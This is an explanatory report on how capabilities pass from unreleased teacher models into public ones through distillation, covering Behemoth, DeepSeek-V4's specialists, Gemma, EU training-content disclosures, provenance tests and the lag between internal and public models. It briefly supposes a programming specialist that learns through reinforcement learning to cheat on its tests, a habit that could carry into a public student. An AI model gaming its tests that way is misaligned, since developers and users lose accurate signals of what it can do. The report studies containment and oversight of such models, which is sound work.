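Meta presented Behemoth as one of the strongest models in the world at the time. In Meta's own tests, the unfinished model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and maths benchmarks. Meta also said the model was hard to post-train. The company had to throw away 95 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with about half for the smaller models, and rebuild its reinforcement learning software to handle the model's size.

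The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had first planned to launch Behemoth in April, then in June, and had then postponed it until the autumn or later. Its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough, and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify a release. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had held it back because of poor internal results. By then Meta had set up a new superintelligence lab, and the teams working on Behemoth had stopped testing it. Meta has never released the model. The flagship it put on the European market in April 2026, Muse Spark, doesn't carry the Llama name.

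Nothing in those reports suggests that Meta withheld Behemoth because it was dangerous. The company wanted Behemoth's abilities in its public models and had announced that it was putting them there. Behemoth is therefore good evidence that an unreleased model can shape a public one, but it is little help in judging how well a company could contain a model it feared, because Meta wasn't trying to contain Behemoth's abilities.

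The order of events does matter for containment. Meta released Maverick before Behemoth was finished, so whatever it later concluded about the teacher, it could not recall the copies of the student that people had already downloaded. The outcome here was only a disappointing product, but a developer that discovered a dangerous tendency in the finished teacher would also be unable to recall the student.

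### Specialists merged into one public model

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, learned from models that each specialised in a single field, such as maths or programming. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), reports more than ten of these teachers.

DeepSeek trained each specialist separately. It fine-tuned the model on examples from the specialist's field, then applied reinforcement learning with prompts and rewards chosen for that field. It also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying how heavily it penalised long answers and how much text the model could work with. V4's three modes, which range from quick replies to very long deliberation, come from this training.

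DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which the maths specialist guided the student on maths problems and the programming specialist on code. The total loss was a weighted sum over all the teachers. For the previous version, V3.2, DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on all fields mixed together. It changed methods because, according to the report, mixed training tends to produce a model worse than the specialists it came from, as does averaging the parameters of several models.

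For this step, DeepSeek compared probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found that scoring only the token the student generated often made training unstable. An outsider copying the method would need complete access to all the specialists.

The technical documentation that DeepSeek (2026) published with V4 lists two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with about 285 billion. Both are free to download under a permissive licence. The list includes none of the specialists, so they meet the definition of an unreleased teacher. The evidence for their role is better than for Behemoth's because DeepSeek describes the whole procedure, including the loss.

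DeepSeek made these specialist teachers to merge them into V4, and it wanted the public model to have all their capabilities. Not releasing them hides only how each specialist behaved before the merger. If reinforcement learning had taught the programming specialist to cheat on its tests, outsiders could look for that habit in V4, but they could not check where it came from or how much worse it had been in the specialist.

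For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek had the model under training grade its own answers, and used reinforcement learning to improve its grading at the same time. A separate reward model would have been a likely hidden teacher, but DeepSeek didn't train one for these tasks, so no separate unreleased judge shaped V4's answers to them.

The chip maker NVIDIA also used specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra, another open-weight model. Two developers of that size are building their best open models this way, so "trained with the help of unreleased models" is becoming an ordinary description of a public model. Readers can learn very little about risk from that description unless the developer also explains what the teachers were.

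### Open students from a closed family

Google's Gemma models are more relevant to containment, because the teacher is more capable than the student and Google guards the teacher's parameters. Google sells access to its large Gemini models but doesn't let anyone download them. Gemma models are small, and anyone can download, run and retrain them.

Google has distilled Gemma models from larger ones for several generations. Its technical reports for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 describe training on a larger teacher's probabilities but don't name the teacher, so readers can't tell whether it was a Gemini model publicly available at the time or one that Google never released.

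Gemma 4, an open model family released in April 2026 in sizes up to 31 billion parameters, learned from closed models and may also have learned from unreleased ones. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the company used "the externally available Gemini 3 family of models" to generate synthetic data. It adds that Google "may use fine-tuned versions of internal models" for the same purpose, but does not confirm that any unreleased model was used.

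A company that keeps a teacher model's parameters secret can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests and withdraw the service. It can't do any of this with a student model that people have downloaded. Anyone can copy and retrain Gemma 4, including whatever it learned from Gemini.

### What developers disclose to the European Union

Google wrote that summary because the European Union's AI Act requires one from every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Open-weight models are not exempt. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

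Developers have to fill in the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). Its section on synthetic data covers any training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", and gives distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning as examples. This wording is broad enough to include soft targets and grading as well as text written by a teacher. The section excludes the use of AI models to clean or enrich data, so it probably doesn't cover teachers that only decide which texts to keep, such as the Llama models Meta used to remove easy examples from Maverick's fine-tuning data.

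The section has separate fields for teachers that are on the market and teachers that are not. A developer must name a general-purpose model that is on the market and, where possible, link to that model's own summary. For "other AI models, including provider's own AI model(s) not available on the market", the developer needs to give only "information", including a general description of the teacher's training data in some circumstances. The developer may therefore leave unnamed a teacher that the public cannot use or test.

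The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is mostly about helping copyright holders and other people with legal rights over the data. The Commission asks about a teacher's own training data partly to stop companies from getting around the rest of the form. Otherwise a company could train an internal model on novels it had no right to use, have that model write a few billion tokens of fiction, train the public model on the result and truthfully report only synthetic data. The Commission doesn't ask for the teacher's size, abilities or test results, which seem more important than its sources for safety but don't matter for this purpose. It also doesn't ask for the exact mix of data, which it regards as a trade secret.

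Five developers' accounts of their flagship models show what this produces in practice.

| Student | Teachers on the market | Teachers not on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Language, vision-language and speech-to-text models, none named | Anthropic models generated "some" of the synthetic data |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | "Specialized internal and third-party models" |
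| Gemini 3 Pro family (July 2026) | The Gemini 3 family | Google "may use" fine-tuned versions of internal models |
| Muse Spark (July 2026) | "A collection of generative AI models" | "See above" |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April 2026, in DeepSeek's own format) | No mention | No mention |

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the plainest admission, an unhedged statement that Anthropic models "not available on the market" generated some of the synthetic data. Anthropic published a similar summary for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, so it seems to count even a restricted release as on the market. If it does, the teachers were probably models that not even its partners had used.

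The same document mentions another route in its section on user data. Anthropic may train on "data derived from Anthropic employees' use of internal-only model versions". For instance, if an engineer asks an unreleased model to repair some code, the record of that session could later become training data for a public model. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the data include the model's side of the conversation. If they do, text from an unreleased model can reach a public one through employees' ordinary work, without anybody setting out to distil it.

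OpenAI said more than the others about why it uses teacher models. It uses internal and third-party models to fill gaps in "domains, languages, tasks, or formats" where specialised training data is comparatively scarce. This makes it more likely that the hidden teachers are narrow tools. The statement also covers all later releases of the model, so readers can't use it to tell whether the teachers changed between versions.

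Google's document of the same title for the Gemini 3 Pro family gives the same answer as the one for Gemma 4, including the word "may". Google ought to know which models it used, but "may" describes only what it permits itself to do. Oddly, the answer also names the "externally available" Gemini 3 family as a teacher of the Gemini 3 Pro family. This could mean that earlier members, on sale since November 2025, taught later ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. It could also mean that Gemini 3 models generated training data before Google released them. The form doesn't distinguish between a teacher that was already public when it was used and one that became public before the company filled in the form.

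Even so, the form improved on what Google had offered before. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the think tank Open Future quoted the earlier model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which ended its list of data sources with "AI-generated synthetic data" and no further detail. Open Future also criticised the Commission for accepting broad ranges where its own proposal had called for precise figures.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark states that a collection of models generated "ideal responses", reference datasets and image captions. In the field for models not on the market, Meta wrote only "See above", but the preceding text doesn't distinguish released from unreleased models. Fifteen months earlier, Meta had published a teacher model's parameter count and training method. Its disclosure rules for others are stricter, since the Llama 4 licence requires anyone who distributes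 a model trained on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of that model's name.

DeepSeek's documentation for V4 is a general model card that doesn't follow the Commission's template. It describes public and licensed data for pre-training, and then question-and-answer pairs that the research team produced "manually or automatically". It doesn't mention any teachers, although DeepSeek had told other engineers that more than ten specialist models trained V4.

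None of the five companies identifies an unreleased teacher or says how much synthetic data it used. The size ranges on the form are too broad to show this. Anthropic and OpenAI both ticked the top range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Even a thousandth of 10 trillion is 10 billion tokens, enough to fill about 75,000 books of 100,000 words each. "Some synthetic data" could mean less than that or a hundred times more.

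The amount of data would be a poor guide to a teacher's influence anyway. In Thinking Machines' experiment with a single calculus problem, the teacher changed the student a great deal through scores alone, with almost no stored data.

The most famous case, Llama 4 learning from the unreleased Behemoth, is missing from these disclosures. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. That deadline applies to Llama 4, and its licence also excludes developers based in the EU, so Meta may never have to describe Behemoth on the form.

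### How researchers graded the disclosures

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades these summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every summary available by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major developer, although the duty to publish them had applied for five months. Most of the large companies have since published summaries, several in the weeks just before enforcement began. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but don't have it.

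The researchers score each summary on up to 242 questions, giving more weight to those that matter most to people trying to use the information. They then grade each summary separately for transparency (how fully and clearly the developer answered) and usefulness (whether a reader could act on the answers).

| Summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
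| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

On the lab's scale, C+ is "adequate", C is "marginal" and D+ is "inadequate". Better answers are possible, since the small French company Pleias got A+ for both transparency and usefulness. NVIDIA's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models got a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

These grades cover the whole form, most of which concerns websites, datasets and users, so they don't measure how openly a company has described its unreleased teachers. In AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026), Google scored 100 percent for completeness on the part about synthetic and other data, even though its answer doesn't make clear whether an internal model was involved. It scored zero for comprehension, which depends on details such as links to the teachers' summaries and descriptions of what the teachers learned from.

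According to AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, the lab also takes the answers as true unless something in the document contradicts them. It has little choice, since it can't see inside the companies. A developer that left out a teacher would lose no marks for it.

Disclosures can have gaps even when the teachers are public. Links to each teacher's summary are meant to let readers trace a model's ancestry step by step, but OpenAI named GPT-5.6 as a teacher of Astra without providing a link. The lab found a summary for one version of GPT-5.6, called Luna, but none for the other two, Sol and Terra, so readers may not be able to find out which models taught them. The lab cites a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the AI Office is now investigating whether developers' summaries comply with the law.

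### Reports that companies have denied or only partly confirmed

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it promised a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, later that year, but never released it. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well, but that the company had chosen to use it internally, to write synthetic data and to serve as a reward model for 3.5 Sonnet. If so, customers would have gotten much of the improvement at the price of the smaller model.

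SemiAnalysis named no source for the story, which was plausible and spread widely. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted it in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, writing that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet in any way, "contrary to some rumors".

Amodei had an interest in the matter but was also in a position to know, and his denial is unusually specific, since "in any way" covers grading as well as synthetic data. It is better evidence than an unsourced report, so 3.5 Sonnet doesn't belong on a list of known cases. The denial leaves open whether 3.5 Opus existed and whether it helped to train any later model. Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 5 confirms that the company was using unreleased teachers by 2026, but that was two years and several generations later, so it doesn't support the earlier report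 about 3.5 Sonnet.

In August 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was using an unreleased reasoning model, code-named Strawberry, to produce training data for its next large model, Orion. OpenAI released a version of Strawberry as o1-preview a few weeks later, and released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. When it announced GPT-4.5, OpenAI mentioned new techniques for training larger models on "data derived from smaller models". That fits the report, though OpenAI didn't identify the smaller models. If the report was right, the teacher was smaller than the student and was unreleased for only part of the time it was useful.

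### Whether outsiders can detect a hidden teacher

A student does carry traces of its teacher. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, showed how to test for descent by asking questions alone. The tester gives the same prompts to the student and the suspected parent, and counts how often they choose the same next token. The tester then does the same with unrelated models, to see how much agreement to expect by chance. If $a$ is the rate of agreement with the suspect, $b$ the rate with an unrelated model, $\bar p$ the average of the two and $n$ the number of prompts, a standard measure of the difference is

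$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}}$$

If a student agrees with the suspected teacher on 62 percent of 1,000 prompts and with an unrelated model on 50 percent, $z$ is about 5.4, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below one in ten million. On collections of more than 600 real models, 90 to 95 percent of the pairs the researchers' test flagged were related, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all related pairs.

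Those were mostly retrained versions of the parent itself, so they started with its parameters. A distilled student may have learned only from the teacher's text, which leaves weaker evidence of its origin. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) studied that harder case in *Who Taught You That?*, with students trained to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Shared words and phrases were unreliable clues. Grammatical patterns were more reliable, because students tended to pick up sequences of parts of speech that the teacher used often, such as an article followed by two adjectives and a noun.

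Both methods compare the student with a list of candidate teachers that the investigator can query. A company can use them when it thinks a rival has copied its product. They cannot identify a teacher that nobody outside can query, so no test of this kind could have settled the argument over Claude 3.5 Opus.

A developer can also deliberately watermark its text by adding a slight statistical bias to the choice of words, which readers don't notice but anyone with the key can detect. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that the bias carries over to a student and can be detected with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the student's training text was watermarked. This test adds little for an unreleased teacher, though, because the developer holds the key and already knows where the text went.

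A model trained on another model's outputs sometimes introduces itself by the other model's name. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT, and many people suspected that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's outputs. But the public web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so a model can pick up the name without deliberate distillation. An internal teacher is less likely to leave this clue, because it may have no public name and the developer may have trained it to introduce itself exactly as the student does.

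A developer's models share much of their data, methods and house style, which makes an unreleased teacher harder to identify. If Claude Opus 5 sounds like an unreleased Anthropic model, it probably also sounds like Claude Opus 4.8, and an outsider who noticed the resemblance would attribute it to Opus 4.8.

An auditor allowed to query the internal teacher model could run the comparison, using the developer's other models as the baseline. The auditor would need only its answers, so the developer could keep the teacher's parameters secret. But the auditor would first have to know that the teacher existed, and the European form doesn't require a company to name it.

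## How much capability passes, how late and how far

Meta credited Behemoth with improving Maverick but gave no figures, and the European disclosure form has no field for them. Readers have to estimate how much capability passes to a student from cases where researchers could test both models. Most are experiments on small models, and a few are model families whose developers published scores for both teacher and student.

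### What predicts a student's performance

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran the largest controlled study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text to find a formula for predicting a student's loss. Loss here is the cross-entropy on real text, so lower loss means better next-token prediction. Every student learned from soft targets alone.

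The formula needs the student's number of parameters $N_S$, the number of tokens it trains on $D_S$, and the teacher's own loss $L_T$. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through $L_T$. A small teacher with long training and a large teacher with short training produce equally good students if the two teachers predict text equally well. The full formula is

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

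where $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 percent, even for models stronger than the ones used to fit it.

The first term, $L_T$, means the student starts from the teacher's errors. The rest is the error the student adds by imitating imperfectly. The last bracket shrinks when the student is larger or trains on more text. The factors in front of it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to copy. Improving the teacher therefore lowers $L_T$ but raises the error from imitation.

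A simplified version with invented constants, $L_S = L_T + k/L_T^3$, has the same shape. For a weak student, with $k = 5$, the student's loss falls from 3.19 to 2.82 and then 2.63 as the teacher's falls from 3.0 to 2.5 and then 2.0. If the teacher's loss falls further, to 1.8, the student's rises slightly, to 2.66. For a more capable student, with $k = 1$, improving the teacher from 2.0 to 1.8 still helps, and the best teacher has a loss of about 1.3.

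Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues showed that it depends on how well each model can learn, which includes the amount of training as well as the number of parameters. In all their experiments, the student's probabilities moved further from the teacher's as the teacher got better. Researchers had often attributed the gap only to the teacher being too large for the student.

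The capacity gap limits what a very strong hidden teacher can pass directly to a small public model, but a developer can get around much of this limit by using a model of intermediate strength. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed in 2019, with image classifiers, that a small network learned more from a medium-sized "teacher assistant" trained by a large network than from the large network directly. A company with a family of models already has candidates for the intermediate role, and so does anyone who downloads a mid-sized open model.

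### When distillation is worth the computation

Distillation looks better or worse depending on which costs the developer counts. With the usual approximations, the total number of arithmetic operations is

$$C \approx 6N_SD_S + 2N_TD_S + 6N_TD_T$$

where $N_T$ is the teacher's number of parameters and $D_T$ the number of tokens it trained on. The three terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher over the student's text, and of training the teacher. (Apple's researchers used a more exact version, since the approximation is poor for small models.)

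If a developer counts all three, ordinary training always gives the better student, so a company that wants one model and has no teacher should train the model directly. If the teacher already exists, the last term no longer counts, and distillation gives the better student up to a certain number of tokens. That number rises with the size of the student, and beyond it ordinary training does better.

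This result helps explain why companies distil from models they never sell. A developer that has trained a large model for its own research has already paid for the teacher, and can spread that cost over many students. For a single student, the best teacher in Apple's calculations was only slightly larger than the student. Behemoth had 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, which would be wasteful for a teacher with no other use. But Meta had also intended to release Behemoth, and codistillation saved most of the compute needed to run the teacher separately. The comparison is rough because Apple's study didn't include mixture-of-experts models like these two.

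Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 has a simpler test. Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with soft targets from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks and the distilled one averaged 67.7. For students of 200 million, 400 million and 1 billion parameters, distillation lowered perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) from 23 to 21, from 19 to 17 and from 17 to 15, respectively.

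Both models in the main test were trained on the same amount of text, but the distilled one used more computation. Running the teacher over 500 billion tokens takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, and training the student takes about 6 × 10²¹. With the same total computation, Google could have trained the ordinary model on more than twice as much text, which would probably have removed some of the distilled model's 7.4-point advantage. The advantage still matters to a developer that is short of good text and has spare computing power.

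A student's loss on web text is also only loosely related to what most people mean by capability. To see whether a student can solve a hard maths problem or write a working program, researchers have to test those skills directly.

### Students tested against their teachers

DeepSeek published such tests with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning traces written by R1, without reinforcement learning or soft targets. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. The figures below are the percentages of problems each model solved on its first attempt.

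| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 97.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 94.3 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 93.9 | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 92.8 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

MATH-500 contains competition maths problems of mixed difficulty, AIME is a harder competition for strong school students, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The best models of 2026 are far beyond R1, but the pattern across the rows is still informative. Even the smallest student reached 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH-500, compared with 36 percent on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, it scored only a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

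Part of these students' scores comes from the models DeepSeek started from, which were already fairly good at maths. A second experiment better isolates the teacher's contribution. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 40.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 72.6 and 57.2 percent for the distilled version. For a model of this size, imitating R1 worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

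Alibaba's Qwen team made a similar comparison for its Qwen3 models later in 2025. This one used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores each token the student writes. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on text from larger Qwen3 models.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
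| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | 55.6 | 42.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced the better model on every test with a tenth of the GPU hours, and Hugging Face cites this result in explaining why so many developers adopted the method in 2026. The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself been through reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore measures how little computing time a developer needs to pass on a skill that some model already has. It doesn't show that a developer could do without reinforcement learning altogether.

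The Qwen team also gave each model 64 attempts at every AIME problem. Distillation raised the share of problems the model solved at least once from 90.0 to 93.3 percent on the 2024 test and from 83.3 to 86.7 percent on the 2025 test, while reinforcement learning did not raise it. One reading is that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while distillation added something new. But each year's test has only 30 problems, so distillation's gain was one extra problem on each test.

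Together AI's more recent *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* tested a single skill. The student was an open model that answered in Thai when users asked for Lao, a closely related language. After distillation from the much stronger Kimi model, it reached 93 percent of the teacher's score at translating into Lao and kept its Thai. Together AI sells the training service it used, and it chose a task on which the student had plenty of room to improve. Even so, the result fits the older evidence that a student of modest size can reach most of its teacher's performance on a narrow skill.

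None of these tests involves a teacher as far ahead of public models as Behemoth was meant to be, or one that a developer held back as dangerous. They show what developers can transfer when they want to, which is what matters for an ordinary product. They are weaker evidence about cases where the developer is trying to keep the teacher's most worrying skill out of the student.

### What passes well and what passes badly

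Ways of reasoning pass easily from teacher to student. A student that learns to write out its working, check results and try other approaches can use those habits on almost any problem, and nearly every training example gives it practice. This probably explains how the smallest R1 student became fairly good at ordinary competition maths from text alone.

Distillation transfers rare facts poorly, because each one appears in few or no training examples and the student has to store it separately. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By that estimate, a student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters has room for about a tenth as many facts, however good the training.

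Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is the clearest case of reasoning passing to a student more fully than factual knowledge. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic data and named OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o as its teacher. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions, by 56.1 percent to 50.6, and on competition maths, by 80.4 to 74.6. On SimpleQA, a quiz about obscure facts, it scored 3.0 percent to GPT-4o's 39.4. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions when it was unsure, so this score understates what it remembered, though probably not by much. The weakness offers only limited reassurance about a dangerous teacher, because a student that reasons well can look up many of the facts it lacks.

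The ability to do the hardest long tasks is also difficult to pass on, partly because small error rates compound. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets 99.8 percent of steps right finishes 67 percent of its attempts, while a student that gets 99 percent right finishes 13 percent. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, but a student trained only on its teacher's good solutions has had little practice at that. Few studies have directly measured a teacher and its own student on long tasks, so this conclusion is weaker than the one about facts.

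A student can also overtake its teacher. In some of Apple's runs, the student ended with a lower loss than its teacher. The formula can't describe those runs exactly, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. Phi-4 overtook GPT-4o in maths because Microsoft went beyond imitation by selecting the data carefully and training the model further. A developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers, so that the student learns from more accurate answers than the teacher would produce unaided.

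A student can also surpass its teachers by learning from several of them. DeepSeek-V4's student learned from specialists that were each strong in one field. Hugging Face describes a related method in GLM-5, an open Chinese model that lost some of its earlier skills as its developers trained it on one kind of task after another. They then used earlier versions of the model as teachers to restore those skills, so the final student was better overall than any single teacher.

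An outsider therefore can't treat a public model's score as a floor or a ceiling for the hidden teacher's. The teacher may be good at a long, difficult task that the public model does badly. When the public model does well, its teacher may be weaker, a specialist or an older model.

### How far the public is behind

Any capability that passes to the public takes some time to arrive. The best public evidence on how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, with performance data for both released and unreleased models. The team was investigating whether AI was speeding up that research,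 but one of its charts plots internal and public models together.

The chart uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The method jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to *epoch ai*, a page of notes on the index, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with those the research group Epoch AI publishes.

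In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Jacob Brinton uses the chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public one from late February to late September 2026. Brinton puts the average at about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the weeks when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5. Each internal model's start date is the day most Anthropic employees could use it. A few researchers would have had it earlier, so the full lag is somewhat longer.

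In a pseudonymous comment on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads a trend of 29 points a year from the same chart. At that rate, 5 points is about nine weeks of progress, and at half that rate it would be 18 weeks. This conversion is uncertain because the trend is uncertain. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

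The gap also varies a good deal around the average. Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, and the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks later. But two unnamed internal models in the same comment share dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress. The commenter thinks the internal and public models are different versions of the same underlying models, which is plausible but a guess.

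Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also did not have free access to the unreleased models. Brinton's figure is a reasonable reading of one chart for one company over seven months.

The chart also measures release lag in general and does not isolate distillation. A company can close the gap by releasing the internal model itself, with new safeguards. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5, so the public didn't have to wait for a student model. The chart doesn't show which public models, if any, learned from the internal ones.

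Training the student can be the shortest step in distillation. Qwen's 1,800 GPU hours would take about 18 hours on 100 GPUs. Distillation during pre-training takes as long as pre-training itself, typically weeks or months, but with codistillation it can run alongside the teacher's own training. Maverick, for example, was released before its teacher, Behemoth, was finished. Most of the delay between a finished teacher and a public student therefore comes from testing, building safeguards and deciding to release, all of which the developer controls.

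Governments can lengthen the delay too. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, from mid-2026, lists three recent cases: Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, the export controls on Fable, and US government restrictions on GPT-5.6. The controls kept Fable off the market for less than three weeks, but Anthropic was still withholding Mythos Preview after four months. By September, GPT-5.6 was on sale and was one of GPT-6 Astra's named teachers.

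Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the gap between internal and public models will widen by default. If progress speeds up, the same lag in weeks will mean a larger difference in ability. He also expects the lag itself to grow. To release a model, a company must build classifiers and interfaces, prepare secure versions for cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press, which takes effort away from the next model. A company that thinks it is close to superintelligence will care less about this year's sales. It may also fear that a public release that visibly threatens jobs will bring a political reaction.

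A cheap student solves only part of that problem, because it cuts the cost of serving customers but the company still has to handle the legal work, safeguards and public relations. If Patel is right about the incentives, a leading developer might hold back strong students along with their teachers. Distillation makes an early release possible and often profitable, but a company can still choose not to release anything.

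Competition creates the opposite pressure, since a company that stops selling good models loses customers to one that continues. In 2026 that pressure was strong enough for Anthropic to put a Mythos-class model on general sale within months of saying it would not release Mythos Preview generally. It's hard to know how long the pressure would last in the race Patel describes, where the leader has more to gain from its own research than from customers.

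### Copies of the copy

Once a student's weights are public, its developer no longer decides who learns from it. Anyone who downloads the model can read all its output probabilities, and so can distill from it with any method its developer used, including soft targets and on-policy distillation. A skill that passed from an unreleased teacher into Maverick or DeepSeek-V4 can be distilled again for as long as someone keeps a copy of the student.

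Developers rely heavily on one another's open models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert writes that NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models were largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. Lambert's team at the research institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models on outputs of both open and closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this.

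A copier who can reach a model only through an interface gets much less, but still gets its answers. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it judged to be attempts at distillation, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax made over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, almost all the delay before a rival could begin distilling a new model came before the model's public release.

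OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month. According to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, the company told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and collected outputs for training. Google has also reported such attempts. These are the companies' own accounts of their competitors, and all three have commercial reasons to present the problem as serious. Toner notes that the companies treated the copying as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract.

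The sixteen million reported exchanges are 20 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. That is enough to matter a good deal in post-training, where developers teach reasoning and coding, but far too little to replace pre-training. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about a thousandth of the mixture that Meta used for Llama 4. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was less than a fifth the size of its own R1 set.

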